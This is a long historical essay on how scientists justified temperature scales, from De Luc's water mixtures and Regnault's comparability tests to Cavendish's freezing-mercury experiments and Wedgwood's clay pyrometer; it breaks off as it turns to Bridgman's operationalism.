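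| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers follow the two-point formula. In the middle bath, the mercury has completed 50% of its expansion between ice and boiling water, the alcohol 44%, and the water 26%. Treating these shares as temperatures assumes that the liquid expands evenly with temperature. Because the three shares differ, this can be true of at most one of the liquids.

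Comparing the instruments with each other does not show which liquid, if any, expands evenly. While mercury rises in four steps of 25 degrees, alcohol rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30. A maker who trusts mercury concludes that alcohol expands faster as it gets hotter. But a maker who trusts alcohol can conclude from the same figures that mercury expands unevenly, because it rises by 1.14 degrees for each degree of alcohol in the lower half of the scale and by only 0.83 in the top quarter. The experiment gives the alcohol reading as a function of the mercury reading, tA = g(tM), with the two readings equal at 0 and 100. The true temperature T does not appear in this function, so both makers can accept every measurement and still disagree about which liquid expands evenly.

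Water was the easiest of the three liquids to rule out, because it cannot serve even as a thermoscope. It shrinks as it warms from the melting point of ice to about 4 °C and expands only above that, so a water thermometer can stand at the same level in two baths when one is hotter. The Accademia del Cimento had noticed in the seventeenth century that water is densest a little above freezing, although according to *Heat* (Fenby, 1987), Boyle could not confirm it and Hooke refused to believe it. The serious candidates, mercury, alcohol and air, have no such fault between the fixed points. To choose among them, experimenters needed an independent way to recognise equal steps of temperature.

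### De Luc's method of mixtures

De Luc calculated the heights of mountains from barometer readings, which he had to correct for temperature. According to the University of Cambridge's pages on him, this is how he first became interested in thermometers. His 1772 treatise, published ten years late, included his experiments on boiling and a long discussion of how to make and use thermometers.

He tested them by mixing hot and cold water. Fenby describes this as the usual eighteenth-century check on a thermometer, and names Brook Taylor, Joseph Black and Adair Crawford among the others who used it. The check relies on people being able to measure out portions of water, even though they cannot measure out portions of temperature.

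1. Take equal amounts of water at 0 and at 100, the two temperatures that the fixed points define.
2. Mix them in a vessel that lets no heat escape. The cold water gains exactly the heat that the hot water loses.
3. If water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, the cold portion rises by as many degrees as the hot portion falls. They meet at 50.
4. Put the thermometer into the mixture. If it reads 50 it is right there, and if it reads 48 it is two degrees too low.

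Unequal portions give other temperatures. If an amount m1 at temperature T1 meets an amount m2 at T2, the heat lost equals the heat gained when m1(T1 − T) = m2(T − T2), so that

T = (m1T1 + m2T2) / (m1 + m2).

One part of boiling water mixed with three parts of ice-cold water should come to 25 degrees. An experimenter with a balance can produce as many intermediate temperatures as he likes this way and calculate them without a thermometer. This was an advance on having only the two fixed points.

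De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80. These are some of the results for mercury that NYU's slides give.

| Calculated temperature | Mercury reading | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 75 | 74.7 | 0.3 |
| 55 | 53.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

He wrote the calculated values as z + 80, z + 75 and so on, where z was the unknown heat left in water at the melting point of ice. He did not need to know z because the calculation used only differences. The mercury thermometer read below the calculated temperature everywhere between the fixed points, and the gap was largest in the middle. For every five calculated degrees, its reading rose by 4.6 degrees just above melting ice and by 5.3 just below boiling, which suggested that mercury expands slightly faster as it gets hotter.

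De Luc compared mercury with six other liquids at the calculated midpoint of 40. The right-hand column gives his readings on the modern scale, where the midpoint is 50.

| Liquid | Reading at a calculated 40 | In °C |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 | 42.1 |
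| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

All seven read low, and mercury came closest. De Luc wrote, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!" He didn't need to claim that mercury was perfect, because anyone who accepted his calculation could use the table to correct mercury's readings.

### The assumption about specific heat

Step 2 of the argument assumes that heat is conserved, so that none appears or disappears in the mixing. Fenby found that this assumption was common from the seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, though seldom stated, and that it was shared by those who thought heat was a substance and those who thought it was motion. Step 3 makes a more troublesome assumption, that the specific heat of water (the amount of heat that warms a fixed quantity of it by one degree) is the same at every temperature from freezing to boiling. To test this, an experimenter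 would add equal portions of heat to some water and check that its temperature rose by equal steps, which would require a thermometer whose steps were already known to be equal.

A worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a cup of water needs 1 unit of heat to warm by a degree at 0 °C, and that the requirement grows steadily to 1.1 units at 100 °C, so that the specific heat is c = 1 + 0.001T. Adding up the heat for every degree from 0 to T gives

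Q = T + 0.0005T².

A cup of boiling water therefore holds 105 units more than a cup of ice-cold water. When the two mix, each cup ends up with 52.5 of those extra units. Solving T + 0.0005T² = 52.5 gives a temperature of 51.2 °C. A perfect thermometer in this mixture would read 51.2, and De Luc would have judged it 1.2 degrees too high. If the specific heat instead fell steadily from 1 to 0.9, the boiling cup would hold 95 extra units, each cup would end up with 47.5, and the true temperature would be 48.7 °C.

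The same arithmetic, run in reverse, gives the change in water's specific heat that would overturn each of De Luc's conclusions. The specific heat would have to fall by about 13 per cent between freezing and boiling for mercury to be exactly right at the midpoint, and by nearly half for alcohol to be right. De Luc's experiment was therefore much better evidence against alcohol than it was for mercury's remaining error of a degree or two, which a moderate change in specific heat could explain.

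Modern measurements show that water's specific heat varies by only about one per cent between 0 and 100 °C. A mixture that lost no heat would have come within about a tenth of a degree of 50 °C, and a mercury thermometer in it would have read within a few tenths of that. Most of the shortfall De Luc found with mercury was probably experimental error, such as heat escaping from the water while he mixed it. But nobody could have shown this in 1772, and for the next half-century people who tried to settle the question by theory reached opposite answers.

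Their theories dealt with caloric, a weightless fluid that many chemists and physicists identified with heat or regarded as its cause. In the version that came from William Irvine, who had worked with Black, the total caloric in a body equals its capacity for heat multiplied by its absolute temperature. The body is like a bucket in which the amount of liquid is the caloric, the width is the capacity and the level is the temperature. If the bucket widens while the amount of liquid stays the same, the level drops.

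John Dalton, the English chemist best known for his atomic theory, applied this to De Luc's mixtures in 1808. Hot and cold water take up slightly less room once mixed than they did apart. Dalton held that a smaller volume means a smaller capacity for heat, so the same heat would make the mixture hotter than De Luc calculated. He wrote that until someone had settled whether specific heat was constant, "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°" to find the true mean temperature.

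The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had reached the opposite result in 1803 from a theory of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Lavoisier's followers divided caloric into a free part, which raises the temperature, and a part that combines with matter and does not affect a thermometer. Haüy thought the combined part makes bodies expand. He reasoned that molecules in cold bodies lie closer together and attract each other more strongly, so more caloric is needed to push them apart. Cold water would then need more heat per degree than hot water, and the mixture would be cooler than De Luc calculated.

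In the worked example, Dalton's correction corresponds to a rising specific heat and moves the true temperature further from mercury's reading. Haüy's corresponds to a falling one and moves the true temperature closer. Each correction followed from a consistent account of heat, but neither man could measure the quantities in his account that were needed to decide between them.

### The caloric theorists' case for air

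Air seemed to avoid these complications. In 1802 Dalton and the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac each reported that all gases expand by the same fraction of their initial volume for the same rise in temperature. Caloric theorists explained this by the attraction between molecules, which they thought resists expansion by different amounts in different liquids and solids. In a gas, they argued, the molecules are so far apart that the attraction is weak, so caloric acts alone and the gas should expand evenly.

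The conclusion does not follow. Gay-Lussac and Dalton found that different gases expand alike, which would also be true if all gases followed the same curve. And even if temperature alone determines the volume of a gas, the relationship may not be linear, as Chang points out in a passage that NYU's slides quote.

The mathematician and physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to fill this gap in 1821 by deriving the straight line from the behaviour of caloric. He assumed that each gas molecule holds an amount c of free caloric, and that caloric repels caloric. The slides reconstruct his derivation in three stages.

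- Two molecules repel each other with a force proportional to c². The pressure of a layer of gas of density ρ on a neighbouring layer of the same density is proportional to ρ² as well. So P = K1ρ²c², where K1 is a constant.
- Molecules also give off caloric into the space around them and absorb it again. Laplace defined temperature as the density of this travelling caloric. It is proportional to the caloric present in the gas, ρc, and to the amount c that each molecule has available to lose. So T = K2ρc².
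- Dividing the first equation by the second removes c and leaves P = (K1/K2)ρT. For a fixed mass of gas the density is inversely proportional to the volume V, so P = KT/V.

So at constant pressure V is proportional to T, and an air thermometer shows true temperature. The algebra is sound, and the final equation has the same form as the modern ideal gas law. But Laplace could not observe c, the density of caloric in empty space, or the force between two particles of caloric. He obtained a straight line because he had defined temperature to contain the same factor c² as the pressure.

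Rival theories of heat show how much the result depends on that choice. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had explained the pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and made it proportional to their mass times the square of their speed. NYU's slides on theories of heat list two later proposals that also treated heat as motion. John Herapath (1820) made temperature proportional to the speed of the molecules, and John Waterston (1843) made it proportional to their mass times the square of their speed. Combined with Bernoulli's law, Waterston's definition makes the volume of a gas at constant pressure rise linearly with temperature. Under Herapath's, the volume rises with the square of the temperature. Since air expands by about 37 per cent between the fixed points, an air thermometer would then read about 48 at the true halfway mark. This two-degree gap comes entirely from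 the definition of temperature, and is about as large as the error De Luc had found in mercury.

### Dulong and Petit

In January 1815 the French Institute announced a prize for work on three problems: how mercury expands in a thermometer between 0 and 200 °C, how bodies cool in a vacuum, and how they cool in different gases. The chemist Pierre-Louis Dulong and the physicist Alexis-Thérèse Petit sent in a partial answer five months later, saying that nobody could find the law of cooling without a better definition of the temperature scale. A law of cooling states how fast the temperature falls for a body a given number of degrees hotter than its surroundings, so unequal degrees would make a simple law look complicated or a complicated one look simple. Piazza (2018), in *The strange case of Dr. Petit and Mr. Dulong*, adds that they already stressed the need to check whether specific heat changes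 with temperature before trusting a thermometer based on expansion.

Napoleon's brief return to power and the unrest after it interrupted the work, and nobody won. The Institute set nearly the same problem the following year, and Dulong and Petit wrote a 113-page paper, which Piazza says experimenters long regarded as a model.

They started with a fault in all earlier measurements of mercury. When a mercury thermometer warms, the glass expands too and makes more room, so the rise in the stem shows only how much more the mercury has expanded than the glass. To remove the glass from the result, they used a siphon, in effect two upright tubes of mercury joined at the bottom. They kept one column in melting ice and heated the other. The columns balance when they press equally at the bottom, that is, when density times height is the same on both sides. The heights are therefore in the same ratio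 as the volumes that equal masses of mercury occupy at the two temperatures:

Vt / V0 = ht / h0.

If the cold column is 500 millimetres high, the column at the boiling point of water will be about 509 millimetres high. The width and material of the tubes make no difference.

Dulong and Petit could now compare the expansion of mercury itself with that of air. For each degree of the air thermometer, mercury and the solids they tested expanded more at high temperatures than at low ones. The specific heats of the metals also rose with temperature. Any one of these results alone could have meant that the air thermometer was at fault. Iron, for example, might have seemed to need more heat per degree when hot because the degrees were larger there. But the specific heats of different metals rose at different rates, so no scale could make all of them constant. A scale that did so for iron would have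 left the specific heat of platinum varying. The rule that equal portions of heat produce equal steps of temperature therefore could not single out one correct scale unless someone first chose which substance was to obey it.

Their best-known result came in 1819, when they announced that the atoms of all simple bodies have the same capacity for heat. The figures they published contain compensating errors, and in 2002 the chemist Carmen Giunta asked whether the pair had made up data. Piazza, who went back to the original papers, rejects the charge. At low temperatures, specific heats fall far below the value the law predicts.

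### Regnault's test of comparability

Henri Victor Regnault, who measured the properties of gases and vapours in Paris in the 1840s, knew this literature well. His *Programme de physique sur la mesure des températures*, part of his thesis, had rejected Dalton's law that a body's capacity for heat grows in proportion to its volume, and had listed the comparison of mercury with air among its topics. The Minister of Public Works then commissioned him to supply the data that engineers needed for steam engines. High-pressure steam is much hotter than 100 °C, and the choice of thermometer mattered more in that range than it did for weather measurements.

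Regnault asked whether differently built thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same situation, not which fluid expands evenly. He reasoned that a thermometer that shows the true temperature must at least always give the same reading in the same circumstances, so all thermometers of an accurate type must agree with each other. Chang calls this requirement comparability. An experimenter can test it by putting several thermometers in a bath, without relying on a theory of caloric.

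Regnault tested mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. The readings below are from thermometers calibrated to agree at 0 and 100. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the difference between the highest and lowest mercury readings.

| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
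| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 200.80 | 200.50 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | – | – | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – | 6.50 |

Between 0 and 100 degrees, mercury thermometers made from different types of glass differed by at most 0.3 degrees, which explains why the problem had attracted so little attention. At 350 they differed by 6.5 degrees, so "the temperature shown by a mercury thermometer" no longer referred to a single value. This conclusion does not depend on the air column, because 360.5 and 354 cannot both be the temperature of the same bath, even if air is worthless as a standard.

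Regnault varied the density of the air in his air thermometers. Each kept the air at a nearly constant volume and measured its pressure by the height of a column of mercury. Pressure therefore replaced volume in the two-point formula, with small corrections for effects such as the expansion of the bulb. In melting ice, the pressures in two of these thermometers, A and B, were 762.75 and 583.07 millimetres of mercury, so the air in B was about a quarter less dense.

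| A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | +0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | −0.02 |
| 239.17 | 239.21 | −0.04 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | +0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | +0.29 |

The largest difference among the air thermometers was about 0.3 degrees, less than a twentieth of the largest among the mercury thermometers. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was "a perfectly comparable instrument" even when filled with air at different densities, and that it was the only one he could use with confidence above 100 °C.

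It seems fair to have varied the glass in the mercury test and the density in the air test, because glass matters far less to an air thermometer. For each degree, glass expands roughly a seventh as much as mercury and less than a hundredth as much as air. A change of glass that noticeably alters a mercury thermometer's reading therefore has little effect on an air thermometer's, and an experimenter can correct for most of that effect. Alcohol would probably have done badly in a test of this kind. A water thermometer reads 26 where an alcohol thermometer reads 44, so one filled with diluted alcohol should read something in between, and two makers who bought spirits of different strengths would get different scales.

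Regnault also tried other gases. Thermometers filled with hydrogen or carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) stayed within about 0.2 degrees of air up to 325 °C. One filled with sulphurous acid gas (sulphur dioxide) agreed with air at 97.56, but read 1.21 degrees lower when air read 195 and 2.95 degrees lower when air read 321. The gases did not all expand by exactly the same fraction between the fixed points, but that alone would not make the thermometers disagree, because the two-point formula divides the difference out. Sulphurous acid gas disagreed with air because its rate of expansion fell as it got hotter. Nothing in Laplace's derivation applied to air but not to this gas, so the experiments counted against his argument even though they supported the instrument he had recommended.

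The air thermometer still depended partly on mercury. Thin tubes led from the hot bulb to the pressure gauge, and Regnault needed to know the temperature of the air inside them. He measured it with mercury thermometers, the type he was about to reject. According to NYU's slides, this was legitimate because the tubes held little air, they stayed at moderate temperatures where mercury thermometers hardly differ from each other or from air thermometers, and the test of comparability applied to the final readings, however he had obtained them. Any error would also have been small. If the tubes held a hundredth of the air and the mercury thermometer was wrong by 0.3 degrees, the result at 330 °C would change by only about 0.01 degrees.

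### What comparability can establish

When two instruments of the same type disagree in the same bath, at least one is wrong, and the type cannot serve as a standard until somebody finds a way to tell the good instruments from the bad. A maker could try to keep the mercury thermometer as a standard by specifying a kind of glass, such as Choisy-le-Roi crystal. The thermometers would then agree if glassmakers could reproduce the crystal exactly, but nobody had a reason to think that mercury in this glass gave a reading closer to the true temperature than mercury in any other.

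Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence. The rival maker who engraved t²/100 on his thermometers could have put the same scale on air thermometers. At the top of Regnault's range, two of these would have read 1153.8 and 1151.9. That difference of about 2 looks larger than the 0.3 between the ordinary air thermometers, but each of the rival's degrees at that height is only about a seventh of an ordinary one. His instruments therefore agree just as closely and would pass every test of comparability that the ordinary ones passed. Whether two readings match does not depend on how the numbers are spaced, so Regnault's method cannot show that the steps are equal. NYU's slides on high temperatures make the same point, that Regnault did not establish that air expands linearly with temperature.

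Nevertheless, Regnault had a cleaner test than De Luc. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later argued that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. De Luc's test also assumed that the specific heat of water was constant and that no heat escaped, so when mercury read 38.6 in his mixture, he could blame the failure of either assumption or the uneven expansion of mercury. Regnault removed as many such assumptions as he could. Chang calls this strategy minimalist overdetermination, which means determining the same quantity in several ways, with as few assumptions as possible, and checking whether the answers agree. With fewer assumptions, a disagreement is harder to blame on anything but the thermometers.

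He still relied on some assumptions. The two bulbs have to be equally hot, so the bath must be well stirred. An experimenter can check this without a numerical scale by swapping the instruments' positions and seeing whether either reading changes. A deeper assumption is the principle of single value, as Chang calls it in a quotation on NYU's slides, which says that a real property never has two different values at once in the same circumstances. Without this principle, 360.5 and 354 would not conflict.

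Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can justify this principle. Experience cannot refute it either, because anyone who gets two values for one property concludes that there was a mistake or that the situation had changed. An operationalist could reject it for temperature, but would then have to accept that thermometers made of different glass measure different quantities. Granados Mateo defends the principle as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. This seems right for Regnault's use of it, since anyone who says that a thermometer reads five degrees too high already assumes that there is one correct temperature. But the principle does not guarantee that the quantity an experimenter has in mind exists, and Chang allows that such principles may turn out to be false.

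The method could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Regnault would have had no standard if thermometers of the same type had disagreed with each other in every case, and two standards with no way to choose between them if mercury had passed the test as well as air but still differed from it. Neither happened, but that depended on how mercury, glass and air behave, and he could not have known it beforehand.

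His verdict also depended on which features he varied and how finely he could measure. Granados Mateo points out that one can always think of another feature to vary, so an experimenter eventually has to judge that the agreement is good enough. Later in the century Pierre Chappuis, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, compared gas thermometers much more precisely. Between 0 and 100 °C, readings from the nitrogen thermometer differed from those of hydrogen by about 0.01 degrees and from those of carbonic acid by about 0.05, always in the same direction. Regnault had treated such gases as interchangeable because his apparatus could not detect differences this small. For the most precise work, people again had to choose a gas, and the Bureau adopted hydrogen.

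Physicists later found a definition of temperature that did not depend on any substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, written after that, still called Regnault's reasons for preferring air cogent. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was less satisfied with a scale tied to one gas, but the new definition confirmed that Regnault had chosen well. According to *T Falls Apart* (2023), a constant-volume air thermometer departs from the theoretical scale by only about 0.63 degrees at 1000 °C, and a constant-pressure one by about 1.2 degrees. No one could have known this in 1847. Regnault's own comparisons reached only about 340 °C, far below the temperature of a pottery kiln or an iron furnace.

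## Measuring beyond the range of the thermometer, 1733 to 1840

Mercury freezes at about −38 °F and boils at about 675 °F. The two-point formula converts the volume of liquid mercury into a number, so it could not be used outside that range. Anyone who wanted to measure the cold of a Siberian winter or the heat of a kiln needed another instrument that relied on a different effect. They could compare it with a mercury thermometer only at temperatures where both worked, not at the temperatures it was built to measure.

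In the cold, people at first left the range of the mercury thermometer without noticing.

### Frozen mercury

The naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia from 1733 to 1743, recorded a temperature of −120 °F. He trusted the figure because he believed that a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not mislead him. In London, the physician William Watson thought such readings "scarce to be doubted", since observers working under Gmelin elsewhere in Siberia had reported similar ones (Jungnickel and McCormmach, *Mercury*, 2016). But mercury shrinks a great deal when it freezes, so once the mercury in a thermometer starts to freeze, the reading can fall by hundreds of degrees while the temperature hardly changes.

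Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, discovered by accident that mercury freezes. In December 1759, with the air outside at −34 °F, he tested how much cold he could produce with nitric acid and pounded ice. According to Charles Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), Braun's thermometer fell to −69, nearly 30 degrees lower than in any earlier experiment of this kind, and he almost stopped there. When he tried again he ran out of ice and used snow, and the mercury sank to −100, then −244, then −352. He took the thermometer out to check the bulb for cracks. The glass was whole, but the mercury did not move for more than twelve minutes. Eleven days later he broke a bulb open and found a solid metal that he could flatten with a pestle.

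Braun's colleague Franz Aepinus noticed that frozen mercury sank in liquid mercury, so it must have contracted as it froze. Braun knew this, yet he still treated the whole fall of his thermometer as a drop in temperature, and insisted that mercury could not freeze above −346 °F. Blagden adds that if Braun had started with an alcohol thermometer, it would have fallen only a few degrees, and he might have given up without learning that mercury freezes.

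Thomas Hutchins, an official of the Hudson's Bay Company, repeated Braun's experiment in 1775 at Albany Fort, in what is now northern Ontario. His mercury fell below −400, and he asked the Royal Society for thermometers marked down to −1,000. In further trials over the next few winters, an alcohol thermometer never fell below −46.

### Cavendish's apparatus

Joseph Black and Henry Cavendish separately found a way to settle the question. Both knew that a freezing liquid stays at one temperature until it is solid, because it gives off heat as it freezes. So an experimenter could use freezing mercury as a bath and read its temperature with a thermometer whose own mercury was still liquid.

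Cavendish, in *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783), explains the apparatus he sent to Hudson's Bay. It was a small mercury thermometer with a bulb less than a quarter of an inch wide, inside a glass cylinder that ended in a ball two-thirds of an inch wide. Hutchins filled the ball with mercury around the bulb and put the cylinder in a mixture of snow and nitric acid. While the surrounding mercury was only partly frozen, the enclosed thermometer could not stand noticeably above or below mercury's freezing point. Hutchins also put a second mercury thermometer directly into the mixture, where its mercury would freeze. As long as that one kept falling, the mixture was still cold enough to freeze mercury.

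Hutchins made the first trial on 15 December 1781 on top of the fort, sheltered by a few deerskins. One assistant called out the seconds and another wrote down the readings. These are some of the readings, from his *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation* (1783).

| Time | Thermometer in the mixture (°F) | Thermometer inside the mercury (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 9:31:00 | −60 | −40 |
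| 9:35:10 | −220 | −40 |
| 9:41:19 | −400 | −40 |
| 9:45:00 | −448 | −40 |

When Hutchins took out the cylinder, the mercury in it had frozen so hard that he could not pull the thermometer free.

Later trials were less consistent. In the second, the enclosed thermometer dropped to −43 before rising to −40, because mercury, like water, can cool a little below its freezing point before it freezes. In four others it fell well past −40 without stopping there, and in one of these it stuck at −79 while the mercury around it was still liquid. Cavendish concluded that the surrounding mercury had become cold enough to freeze the mercury in the thermometer without freezing itself. He admitted that if he had seen only these four trials, he would have suspected that mercury freezes more easily in the vacuum of a thermometer than in the open, but other results persuaded him otherwise. An enclosed thermometer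 stood at −40 or −41 for more than an hour while the frozen mercury around it slowly melted. Hutchins also froze mercury in an open pot, and once in the winter air alone, and thermometers dipped into it again read −40.

The thermometers then went back to London, where Cavendish and several others checked them by the method that the Royal Society's committee had published in 1777. The thermometer Cavendish relied on read 32 in melting ice but 215.3 in boiling water, instead of 212. Its degrees were therefore slightly too small, and the 72 it showed between the melting point of ice and the freezing point of mercury equalled about 70⅔ correct degrees. This put the freezing point of mercury at −38⅔ °F, which Cavendish rounded to −39. The modern value is −37.9.

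The experiment shows very well that mercury freezes at a fixed temperature, since this requires only a thermoscope that returns to the same mark. The figure of −39 also depends on the assumption that mercury contracts as evenly for 70 degrees below the melting point of ice as it does above it. Two alcohol thermometers that Hutchins dipped into the same freezing mercury read between −28½ and −30. De Luc had argued in 1772 that mercury contracts evenly all the way down to its freezing point and that alcohol does not, but his mixtures of hot and cold water could not test this below the melting point of ice.

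In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet produced better evidence. According to NYU's slides, he compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces an electric current when heated or cooled. The two agreed in a paste made with dry ice, which is far colder than freezing mercury. The thermocouple then gave −40.5 °C for the freezing point of mercury, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that. Chang calls this "quite an impressive consistent ring of measurement methods". Hutchins's alcohol thermometers need not contradict it. Alcohol contracts less per degree in the cold than between the fixed points, so a scale extended downwards from those points will read too high, even if alcohol contracts fairly evenly below the melting point of ice.

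### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The problem was obvious at the hot end, because a mercury thermometer would burst in a kiln. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood had to describe his fires as "red", "bright red" or "white", and could not reliably repeat a firing that had gone well. He first tried to judge heat by the colour of fired clay that contained iron, but people see colours differently and have no exact words for them. Clay also shrinks when fired, and the shrinkage was easier to measure. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), Wedgwood reported that it began at a low red heat and continued regularly up to the hottest fires he could make.

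His gauge consisted of two straight brass bars, 24 inches long, fixed half an inch apart at one end and three-tenths of an inch apart at the other. An unfired piece of clay just fitted the wide end. After firing, the user slid the piece along until it stuck, and read the number engraved there. Wedgwood divided the length into 240 degrees, so the gap narrowed by 1/1,200 of an inch for each degree, which is 1/600 of the original width of the clay. If b0 is the width before firing and b the width after, the reading is

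W = 600 (b0 − b) / b0.

A piece that shrank by a fifth therefore read 120. Zero was a red heat fully visible in daylight, and the hottest furnace he had made reached 160.

Wedgwood's instrument was already useful. He found that one glassworks melted its flint glass at 114 degrees on his scale and another at 70, apparently without the workmen knowing. He could also tell how hot an ancient kiln had been, because fired clay shrinks again only when heated above its original firing temperature. Roman and Etruscan fragments began to shrink at between 20 and 32 degrees. None of these comparisons required every degree to represent an equal step in temperature. Burgess and Le Chatelier (1912) later described the instrument as only an arbitrary apparatus for comparison, which is a fair description of a thermoscope.

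But nobody could relate "28 degrees Wedgwood" to the Fahrenheit scale. Clay starts to shrink only at temperatures well above mercury's boiling point, so the two scales did not overlap.

### The silver bridge

Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), tried to join the two scales with a piece of silver, which expands both in boiling water and at red heat. He slid the silver along a gauge of pipe clay and charcoal, which expands much less, and read how far it went.

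1. He set the silver's zero at 50 °F.
2. In boiling water, at 212 °F, the silver read 8. An increase of 162 °F had moved it 8 divisions, so each was worth 20¼ °F.
3. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600 °F, it read 27½. This gave 550/27½, or 20 °F per division, and he was delighted with the agreement.
4. He then put the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven. At a low red heat the clay read 2¼ and the silver 66, which he converted to 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370 °F.
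5. In a stronger fire the clay read 6¼ and the silver 92, or 1,890 °F.
6. Four degrees of clay therefore matched 520 °F, so each was worth 130 °F, and the clay's zero fell at 1,077½ °F.

The conversion was

F = 1,077.5 + 130 W.

Here are some of the melting points it implied, with modern values from NYU's slides.

| Metal | Wedgwood's reading | Converted (°F) | Modern value (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
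| Copper | 27 | 4,587 | 1,984 |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717 | 1,763 |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237 | 1,948 |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977 | 2,100 to 2,190 |

On this scale, his hottest furnace reached 21,877 °F, about twice the temperature of the surface of the Sun.

Part of the trouble was that Wedgwood worked out the Fahrenheit value of a clay degree over an interval of only four degrees, then applied it over 160. The melting point of cast iron lies 127¾ degrees above his lower point, about 32 times the distance between his two points, so any error in the upper point is about 32 times larger at cast iron. If the silver read 10 °F too high at the upper point, the melting point of cast iron would be 320 °F too high. If the clay interval was really 4½ degrees instead of 4, a difference of 1/2,400 of an inch on the clay, each degree would be worth about 116 °F, and the melting point of cast iron would fall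 by more than 1,800 °F.

The upper point was certainly wrong. Wedgwood's silver was still solid at what he called 1,890 °F, but silver melts at 1,763 °F. He had no way to notice, because on his own scale silver melted at 4,717 °F. He had tested how silver expands only up to 600 °F and assumed it kept expanding at the same rate. Dulong and Petit later found that the metals they tested expand more for each degree at high temperatures. The same behavior in silver would make a silver gauge read too high.

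A more accurate link to the Fahrenheit scale would not have fixed Wedgwood's scale, because the clay also shrank unevenly as the temperature rose. By modern values, one of his degrees equals about 28 °F on average between red heat and the melting point of gold, but only about 2 °F between the melting points of gold and cast iron. A linear conversion that was correct for gold would still have put cast iron at about 4,700 °F. NYU's slides list a later conversion that made each degree roughly half as large as Wedgwood had. It gave 2,518 °F for gold, which was much closer to the modern value, but 8,696 °F for cast iron, which was still far too high.

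Wedgwood looked for an independent check. He had read about the ice calorimeter of Lavoisier and Laplace, which measures the heat in an object by how much ice it melts. He heated a piece of clay in boiling water and put it in a hollow in ice. The first trial produced 22 grains of water, the second 12 and the third less than three drops. The ice was soaking up the meltwater, and some of the water was refreezing, so he gave up.

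Wedgwood also ran out of his original clay. His *Additional Observations on Making a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1786) reports that he had bought the land it came from, but that clay dug at the same depth from an adjoining pit shrank differently, as did clay from elsewhere in Cornwall. He eventually mixed one of these clays with an aluminium compound made from alum until it shrank like the first batch. Anyone else who wanted to make a Wedgwood thermometer would have needed a sample of his clay to match, which was a serious fault by the standard of comparability that Regnault later applied to mercury and air thermometers.

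### Four unproved rivals

Other experimenters soon measured high temperatures by methods that gave much lower results. James Prinsep, in *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* (1828), suspected that most attempts had been "abortive". Frederic Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer* (1830), claimed that a pyrometer (a thermometer for great heat) he had described in 1821 had corrected "highly erroneous notions" about high temperatures. The main alternatives to clay each relied on an assumption that nobody had shown to be true at such temperatures.

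- A metal pyrometer measures how much a bar expands, often one of platinum because it melts only at a very high temperature. The user has to assume that the metal expands evenly.
- With the cooling method, the experimenter times how long a hot object takes to cool to a temperature that a mercury thermometer can measure, and works backwards. This requires a law of cooling that holds for very hot objects.
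- In calorimetry, the experimenter drops the hot object into ice or cold water and measures how much ice it melts or how much it warms the water. To convert that heat into a temperature, he has to assume that the object's specific heat is the same when it is hot as when it is cool.
- An air pyrometer works like an ordinary air thermometer but needs a bulb that survives the heat. Prinsep made his of gold and Pouillet made one of platinum. They had to assume that air expands evenly at temperatures far above any that even Regnault would later test.

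The results agreed only roughly. In the table that NYU's slides take from Chang, the alternatives to clay gave melting points from 1,301 to 2,590 °F for gold and from 1,601 to 3,479 °F for cast iron. But even the highest figure was less than half of Wedgwood's for gold and less than a fifth of his for cast iron.

Chang argues that each alternative was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". This seems to be how Wedgwood's scale lost. The alternatives agreed too loosely to show which of them was best, but closely enough to make his figures very hard to believe. Anyone defending his figures would have had to explain why methods based on several different effects were all wrong in the same direction by thousands of degrees.

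### When is an extension justified?

Bridgman defined every concept by the operations that measure it. He would have objected that "temperature" in a kiln was a new concept with the same name as the old one, so there was nothing for a kiln measurement to get right or wrong.

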